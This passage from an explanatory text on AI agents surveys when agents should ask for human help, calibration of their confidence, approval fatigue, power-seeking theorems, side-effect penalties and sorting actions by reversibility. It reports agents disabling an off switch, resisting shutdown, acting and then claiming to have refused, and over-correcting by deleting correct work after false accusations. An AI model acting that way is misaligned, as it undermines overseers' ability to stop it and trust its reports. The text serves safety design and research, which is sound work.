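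### Passing single steps to a larger model

An agent can also hand over one step at a time. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small, cheap language model proposes each action. If the model's uncertainty about its proposal exceeds a threshold, a larger, more expensive model chooses the action instead. The best measure of uncertainty was based on perplexity, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the words it wrote. Piatrashyn and colleagues used 100 trial runs to set the threshold so that the agent would consult the larger model about five times per task.

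They tested the system on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, with a limit of 50 steps per task.

| Who chose the actions in ALFWorld | Tasks completed | Cost of 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone (Qwen3-80B) | 68.3% | $9 |
| Small model, with random steps passed to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | $14 |
| Small model, with doubtful steps passed to GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | $16 |
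| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45 |

The agent passed about 15 percent of its steps to the larger model and did as well as GPT-5.2 alone for about a third of the cost. (The difference between 80.8 and 78.3 percent is within the margin of error.) Passing on steps at random brought 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained, so most of the improvement came from having the larger model take some of the steps, whichever they were. Using the measure of doubt to choose the steps added the other 3.8 points. That gain could be chance in this comparison alone, but Piatrashyn and colleagues report that choosing doubtful steps beat random choice in every combination they tried.

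In MiniGrid, a simulated maze with a locked door, the small model alone succeeded 85.5 percent of the time. Handing doubtful steps to GPT-5.2 raised this to 95.0 percent, but GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0 percent.

The system decides whether to hand over a step based only on the small model's uncertainty, not on whether the larger model would do better. A larger model usually does better, but not always. In a harder version of the maze, where the agent could see only part of it, the small Qwen model succeeded 63 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 86.5 percent, and two larger Qwen models only about 20 percent. Handing uncertain steps to either of the larger Qwen models would probably have made the agent do worse.

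In ALFWorld, the calls for help also came mostly towards the end of a task. The small model grew less certain as it got deeper into a plan that wasn't working. Much of its uncertainty therefore resulted from earlier mistakes, though it would have been more useful as a warning before them.

### What an agent's stated confidence is worth

Lin and colleagues studied this timing directly by having agents state, at every step, the probability that the whole task would succeed, then comparing these forecasts with the outcomes. They tested agents on ALFWorld and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. The table gives the average forecast minus the share of runs that succeeded, so a positive number means overconfidence.

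| Model and task | Success rate | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four were overconfident late in a run, though the late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 forecasts. An agent that is still looking for a pan after 40 steps usually fails, but its forecast hardly reflects that. An average over all steps can hide the problem, because forecasts that are too low at the start cancel out ones that are too high at the end.

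Errors of this size make a threshold nearly useless. If Gemini's early overconfidence of about 0.25 also applied when it stated a confidence of 0.9, its real chance of success would be about 0.65. Under Chow's rule with d at 0.1, it would still go ahead, with an expected loss of about 0.35, more than three times the loss of 0.1 from abstaining.

Stated confidence was also a poor guide to which runs would succeed in ALFWorld. In comparisons between a random moment from a successful run and one from a failed run, Qwen gave the successful run the higher forecast 53 percent of the time and Llama only 29 percent, where chance would give 50 percent. Predicting success for whichever run had taken fewer steps so far was right about 76 percent of the time. For Gemini on HotpotQA, by contrast, the forecasts carried some information and the step count carried none. A designer therefore has to test the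 signal on the task where the agent will use it.

*Recalibration* uses past results to correct an agent's average overconfidence, replacing each stated probability with the success rate that usually goes with it. It can't add information that the forecasts lacked. When applied to Llama's forecasts, it replaced almost all of them with the average success rate. The new forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a threshold can only let almost every step through or stop almost all of them.

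Combining the agent's confidence in single steps doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a task needs two steps to succeed, and each has a 0.5 chance. Multiplying gives 0.25, but the true chance could be 0.5 if the steps depend on the same fact and succeed or fail together, or 0 if each succeeds only when the other fails.

The ALFWorld runs also show why a warning has to come early. In runs with an error, the first came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama, and both models' confidence in the action at that step was about 0.85. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake. Yet no more than one in ten went on to succeed, because the agents had spent too many of their 50 steps on the repair.

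These results come mostly from small models in simulations, and they concern what the agents stated. ReDAct used the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which may be a better signal.

To decide whether to ask for help, an agent needs to know how much asking would improve its chance of success, as well as how likely it is to fail. Suppose two travel agents each have a 0.6 chance of success. One has not yet cancelled the old flight, and asking the traveller a question would raise its chance to 0.95. The other has cancelled it, and asking would raise its chance only to 0.62. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1, only the first agent should ask, but a threshold on the risk of failure would make both ask or neither. Lin and colleagues favour a proposal to estimate how much each kind of intervention would improve the result, and to intervene when the improvement is greater than the penalty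 for intervening. They note that methods for making such estimates are still at an early stage.

### When people stop reading the requests

A lower threshold for asking may be safer when the helper is another model. The small model's 1,447 requests to GPT-5.2 in ALFWorld cost about $8.50. But a person who spent a minute on each would need about 24 hours, and long before the end would probably begin to approve them without reading them, a problem called *approval fatigue*.

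Suppose an agent at a pumping station takes 100 actions a day, of which 2 are harmful. It asks a supervisor about the actions it doubts most. She has time to read 10 requests a day. She stops any harmful action she reads about and approves the remaining requests without reading them.

| Requests per day | Harmful actions among them | Share of requests she reads | Harmful actions she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
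| 10 | 1.5 | All | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.7 | Half | 0.85 |
| 50 | 1.9 | A fifth | 0.38 |
| 100 | 2 | A tenth | 0.2 |

As the threshold is lowered, she sees more of the harmful actions, but beyond 10 requests more of them also get through. Her attention could decline more steeply in practice, because someone who has approved 200 harmless requests in a row may stop reading them altogether.

The penalty for asking, d, therefore grows with the number of requests. An eleventh request takes a minute of the supervisor's time and also draws her attention away from the other ten. The designer would do better to start from the number of requests the supervisor can read properly and set the threshold to produce about that many. The designer also needs to check the actual number once the system is running. ReDAct aimed at five requests per task but made about 3.6, because the larger model's help changed the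 situations that the smaller model faced afterwards.

A supervisor who approves requests without reading them can also mislead the agent. Suppose the agent estimates that an action has a 0.6 chance of being right and assumes that its supervisor judges correctly 80 percent of the time. After she approves the action, the agent will raise its estimate to 0.86, even though her approval carries no information about the action. If it also uses her approvals to learn which actions it no longer needs to ask about, it will ask less often without any evidence that it should.

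A designer can measure the problem by inserting a few test requests that the supervisor ought to refuse and that trigger no real action, then counting how many she approves. If she approves many, the agent has to ask less often. One way to achieve this is for people to rule on whole classes of action in advance, for example by withholding every tool that could open the dam's main gates. This works only if someone can tell beforehand which kinds of action are dangerous. Penalties for side effects are meant for cases where nobody can, and they give the agent a reason to avoid large changes.

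## Limiting what an artificial agent changes on its own

The valley council gained by keeping its options open until it knew more about the dam. An artificial agent can gain in the same way, but its options grow with every bank account, computer and password it controls, and it loses them all when somebody switches it off. An agent that valued its own open options might therefore gather resources and resist being stopped.

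### Why most goals favour staying switched on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that collect as much reward as possible, where a reward function assigns a number to every state of the world. It proves that such an agent can have an incentive to seek power even if its reward function does not specifically reward power.

Suppose a machine can either let somebody switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and settle in any of three others. If we start with any reward function that gives the four states different rewards, and shuffle those rewards among the states in every possible way, the "off" state gets the highest reward in a quarter of the shuffles. If only the reward of the final state counts, the machine should avoid being switched off in the other three quarters. If staying on led to 999 possible final states, that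 share would be 99.9 percent.

Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from s. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2. A state from which the agent chooses one of two states to stay in permanently has power 2/3, and with three to choose from, the power is 3/4.

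The general theorem compares two sets of places where an agent could end up. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, at least as many shuffles of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The proof assumes the agent behaves optimally and can observe everything in a world with finitely many states. The result about shutdown also assumes the agent maximises its average reward over the long run, so it may not apply to an agent that cares mainly about the next minute. As Turner and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem counts every shuffle equally, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately.

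Critics accept some of this but question how much it predicts. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's objection that randomly selected desires make some choices more likely but guarantee none of them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the claim that power is useful for most goals, using a more general model than the theorem's. But he also proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by power. Controlling the dam's gates and controlling a large bank account each let an agent do things the other doesn't, so we can't tell which it would prefer without knowing its goals. The prediction is firmer if one option would give the agent almost complete control, because that option includes nearly everything the others offer.

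Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help many agents from the claim that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the theorems don't establish the second claim. As an analogy, he says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it answered no. That is weak evidence of how a model would act, since in tests of abstaining, some agents acted first and then claimed to have refused.

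Thorstad's distinction is a good one, but a designer who accepts it still has reason to worry, because an agent could do a lot of damage without disempowering anybody. We also shouldn't assume that an agent will be indifferent to being stopped if nobody knows its exact goals.

### Whose options to protect

Keeping options open can also make an agent careful. Turner and colleagues note that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options. But the same tendency makes the robot harder to switch off, so the designer has to decide whose options the agent should preserve.

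The options that matter are those of the people who own the room, including the option to give the robot different instructions later. Because it is hard to list everything the owners might want, several methods use the robot's own abilities as a proxy. If the robot can no longer put flowers in a vase, its owners probably can't either. The proxy fails when the robot gains abilities by taking options away from its owners, as it would by seizing control of the house.

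### Putting a price on lost options

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for carrying a box across a room. A vase stands on the shortest path, and walking round it takes extra time, which reduces the reward to 9. Breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward, so the robot pushes past and breaks it.

A simple remedy is to penalise the robot if it can no longer return the room to its starting state. But the penalty would be the same for breaking one vase or a hundred. If the job required something irreversible, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, the robot would incur the penalty anyway, and further damage would not increase it.

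Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead penalise the robot according to how many states it has put out of reach. They compare the present state s with a baseline state s′:

d(s) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

N is the number of possible states. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. The robot's reward falls by β × d(s), where β is a weight the designer sets.

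If the robot can stand in four places and the vase can be whole or broken, the room has eight possible states. The robot can reach all eight while the vase is whole but only four once it is broken, so breaking the vase gives d = 0.5 and walking round it gives d = 0. A weight above 2 makes the robot walk round. With two vases there are 16 states, and d is 0.5 for breaking one and 0.75 for breaking both.

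*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduce, looks at how well the robot could do other jobs. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it could expect from job i if it now took action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The robot's adjusted reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The fraction is the total change in the agent's ability to do the other jobs, divided by what that ability would be if it did nothing. In the table below, each route counts as a single action. Broken pieces make sweeping harder, and the longer route leaves less time to fetch the post.

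| Other job | Value if the robot does nothing | After pushing past | After walking round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering the flowers in the vase | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sweeping the floor | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Fetching the post | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Total change | | 5 | 0.5 |
| Change as a share of 10 | | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Pushing past is now worth 10 − 0.5λ and walking round 9 − 0.05λ, so the robot walks round if λ is between about 2.2 and 180. Above 180, it gives up the job. If the vase blocked the only route, the robot would break it when λ was below 20 and give up the job when λ was higher. The results in *Conservative Agency* suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the robot does something useful. In this room, a designer who did that would stop just below 180, far above the 2.2 or so at which the robot would start pushing past the vase.

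The list of other jobs doesn't have to include the one people turn out to care about. In small simulated worlds, Turner and colleagues generated the jobs at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Many jobs depend on the same things, such as a clear floor, so protecting the ability to do a few of them protects the rest.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, offer a reason for all this, which is that somebody may want the robot to do another job in the same room later. They add a reward for how well it could do an unknown future task:

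extra reward = β × D × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of task i, Vᵢ(s) is how well the robot could do it from state s, and D is 1 when the present job ends and 1 − γ before that. If the future task is to bring about one of the room's eight states, chosen at random, a robot that walked round the vase can do all eight tasks, while one that broke it can do four. If we ignore the time tasks take, walking round is worth 9 + β and pushing past is worth 10 + 0.5β, so β must again be above 2 for the robot to prefer walking round.

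### Choosing the baseline

All these methods compare what the agent has done with something else, and a poor choice of comparison gives the agent bad incentives.

| What the penalty compares the present with | What the agent may gain by doing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Preventing or undoing harmless change | Taking sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
| A world where the agent never acted | Undoing its own good work | Saving a vase from the end of a belt, collecting the reward and putting it back |
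| A world where the agent does nothing at this step | Leaving a harm it has set in motion | Opening a door and letting the wind knock over a vase |

The vase on the belt would have broken if the robot had never acted. Once the robot saves it, the room differs from that baseline at every step. If the penalty for this difference is 0.2 per step and 15 steps remain, the robot can avoid a total penalty of up to 3 by letting the vase break after all.

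Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment solves this problem, because the robot is penalized for the rescue only once. But it creates another when the robot has to open the door to leave the house. The robot is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the robot gets no reward for closing it. If closing the door takes any time, the robot will leave it open. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended in 2020 comparing with a world where the agent follows the default from the start. They use the default only to rule out future tasks that would have become impossible anyway, so that the robot has no reason to take the customer's sushi.

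Their experiments support this. An agent with the exact future-task reward interfered with the sushi in every run without the baseline and in none with it. An agent that approximated the reward with a neural network interfered an average of 0.64 times per run without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. This second agent was less reliable at avoiding side effects, causing an average of 1.04 per run in a puzzle with three boxes, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

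Even with a good baseline, an agent can avoid a penalty for letting harm happen. Suppose an agent controls a dam's gates during a flood. If a town would flood without the agent, the agent isn't penalized for keeping the gates closed, and it may be penalized for opening them. Krakovna and colleagues say that harms the agent didn't cause aren't side effects. That definition is reasonable, but it means the designer must make protecting the town part of the agent's task.

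An agent can also change too much by gaining abilities. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the off switch makes the agent better able to do nearly every other job, so a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage it. The attainable utility formula uses absolute values, so its penalty counts gains as well as losses. In tests on five small simulated worlds, one version of the method left the switch alone and avoided the other four failures, while a version that counted only losses disabled the switch.

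The agent also had to look far enough ahead. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch added a raw penalty of only 1 if the agent compared it with doing nothing for one step, because the agent could still have disabled the switch on the next step. The penalty would have been 250 if the agent had compared it with actually being shut down. Penalising gains also discourages useful improvements, such as a new flood-warning system that the agent could use.

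Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that important problems with such penalties remain unsolved. One practical problem is how to set λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts λ while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee is useful when each bad outcome is small, but a limit of 1 percent still allows about ten bad outcomes in 1,000 actions, and one of them could be as serious as a burst dam.

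### Assuming the worst and asking a mentor

A penalty works only if the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that allows for its own ignorance by being pessimistic about how the world works, and that can learn from a mentor.

Suppose the agent at the dam has three plausible models of an old gate. Opening the gate is worth +5 in the first, +3 in the second and −20 in the third, where the gate jams. Leaving it closed is worth 0 in all three. An agent that judges each action by its worst plausible model, much as gamma-maximin does, will leave the gate closed and never learn on its own whether it jams. If the agent's mentor, an experienced engineer, opens the gate and it works, the agent can discard the third model and open the gate itself next time.

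"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will avoid causing any unprecedented event of a chosen class, with a probability as high as the designer likes. The designer doesn't need to define which events are bad. The agent can also do at least as well as a mentor to whom it can defer. But the paper offers no practical algorithm except where the set of possible models is very simple.

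In the gate example, this kind of protection depends on the agent having a model on which the gate jams. Without one, its worst case is +3 and it will open the gate. The protection also depends on the engineer being available and careful. If she has often flooded the lower fields, flooding them is no longer unprecedented, so a guarantee against unprecedented events doesn't cover it. If a flood is coming, leaving the gate closed may be the worst choice on every model, so the agent can't assume that doing nothing is cautious.

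Designers can apply the same pessimism to the agent's goals. An agent that uses inverse reward design considers the various goals its designers might have meant and avoids risk across all of them. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent avoids unfamiliar situations whether they would be good or harmful.

### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes avoiding the problem by building a system that has no goals. This "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely things are and leave the acting to others, much as the council's geologist gives a probability that the rock will hold but doesn't build dams. Researchers could use it to help them build more capable systems safely.

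A predictor could still influence the world through its answers. If it predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The proposal includes training the system towards an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, and restricting it to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the prediction.

The main objection is that even a predictor that has no goals becomes part of an agent when a person or program acts on its answers. Suppose a program lists 1,000 plans for raising the dam's income, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to succeed, and carries out the plan with the highest probability. Together, the program and the predictor form an agent, which will buy up the valley and disable the flood alarms if that plan is the most likely to succeed.

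The objection is correct about that program, but the separation still has some value because it lets people make the decisions themselves. They can use the same predictor to estimate how likely each plan is to cause harm, and reject any plan whose risk is above a limit. They can also read the plans before acting on them. But the proposal doesn't ensure that whoever runs the program will use these safeguards, and somebody in a hurry may prefer to connect the predictor directly to the bank account.

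### Sorting actions before the agent starts

A designer who can't calculate these penalties for an agent that edits files or books travel can apply the same idea by hand, by sorting the agent's actions in advance according to three questions:

- Can somebody undo the action?
- What would be lost by waiting?
- Can the agent reach someone competent to approve it?

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, gives a reason to begin with reversibility, which is that an action on a computer can be as final as building a dam. A single keystroke, for example, can execute a $500 million trade. Li argues that systems built to maximise expected value commit too early because they ignore quasi-option value, but this is true only of a system that treats each choice as one it must make now or lose.

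*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent believes from what it has changed in the world. The agent's operators can always restore its earlier beliefs by deleting part of its record, but they can only sometimes reverse its changes to the world. The agent should therefore be free to read and check things, limited only by the time this takes, as long as doing so doesn't disclose or alter anything.

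Other actions need finer distinctions. *POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible they are from 0 to 1. If an action's label has a weight of 1, the action scores 1 if it has an exact reverse, 0.8 if people can make it good at a loss of 20 percent, and 0 if it has effects outside the system. At the same weight, an action that people can undo only within 24 hours scores 1 during that time and 0 afterwards.

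Designers also need to check the labels that tools often come with, such as "read-only" or "destructive". *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the standard behind these labels treats them as advisory. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. Their draft ratings disagreed with the tools' own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. An AI-assisted reviewer approved ratings for 148 tools, and only 75 of these matched the draft, so the draft ratings are also uncertain.

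Even so, the finer scale seems to help. In recorded runs, Waghmare and Sufi could trace 29 attacks to a particular action. A guard based on the finer scale held that action for approval in all 29, while a rule that separated only reading from writing did so in 18. The guard added nine requests for approval over 1,209 harmless runs, few enough for a supervisor to read properly.

Classifying actions one at a time can miss their combined effects. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) divides a financial agent's actions into twelve classes, from reading records to creating other agents, and warns that several agents together may be able to do things that none can do alone. A limit on each payment should therefore come with a limit on the total.

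With the actions sorted, the designer can set a rule for each kind.

| Kind of action | If a competent approver answers | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reads or checks without changing anything | No approval needed | Go ahead |
| Easy to undo | No approval needed, but keep a record | Go ahead and keep a record |
| Hard to undo, and waiting does little harm | Follow the answer | Stay in the safe state |
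| Hard to undo, and waiting does serious harm | Follow the answer | Do only what somebody authorised in advance |

A competent approver has the knowledge to judge the action, the authority to allow it and time to read the request. The safe state is whatever does the least harm while nobody is in charge, which may not mean stopping. A dam's gate controller that stopped during a flood could put the town under water, so its engineers might program it to keep the reservoir below a certain level until somebody answers.

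*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that had done a job correctly and were then falsely accused of a mistake. Many accepted the accusation and damaged their own correct work. The researchers then blocked deletions and other irreversible steps until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. In runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, this reduced such over-correction by about 72 percent. The agents still often confessed to mistakes they hadn't made, but that does less damage than deleting a file.

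### Cancelling and rebooking a flight

The same rules apply to the agent whose traveller wants to cancel her flight and take a window seat on the next one. Suppose the new ticket costs $300 and is nonrefundable. The old ticket is refundable for $150 until 6 p.m., and the airline will hold a seat on the next flight for free until 4 p.m.

| Step | Can somebody undo it? | What waiting risks | Rule |
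|---|---|---|---|
| Read the fare rules and look for seats | It changes nothing | Losing the seat | Go ahead |
| Hold a window seat | Yes, the hold lapses by itself | Losing the seat | Go ahead |
| Buy the new ticket | No | The hold ends at 4 p.m. | Ask |
| Cancel the old ticket | No | The refund ends at 6 p.m. | Ask, and cancel only after buying |

The agent can put both commitments into one request, which gives the traveller less to read. The request should state the new flight's time, the net cost of $150 and the 4 p.m. deadline. The traveller can judge whether the later flight suits her, but if her employer is paying, the agent may also need its travel office to approve the price. Approval should cover only what the request described, so if the price rises to $340, the agent has to ask again.

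Even after she says yes, the agent should buy the new ticket before cancelling the old one, so that she keeps her old seat if the purchase fails. If the purchase succeeds and the cancellation fails, she has two tickets and loses the refund, but she can still travel. A single-step exchange would be better still, if the airline offers one.

If she hasn't answered by 4 p.m., the safe state is to let the hold lapse, keep the old ticket and tell her so. The decision is harder just before 6 p.m., when the refund is about to expire. Suppose cancelling the old ticket leaves her $150 better off if she no longer wants that flight, but $450 worse off if she does. Cancelling is then better only if there is more than a 75 percent chance that she no longer wants it.

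An agent that put this chance at 90 percent would expect to save her $90 by cancelling. But if it was as overconfident as Gemini was early in its runs, the real chance would be about 65 percent, and cancelling would lose her $60 on average. The agent's confidence is therefore a poor basis for deciding without her. When she first makes the request, she can say whether the agent should give up the refund or the flight if it can't reach her.
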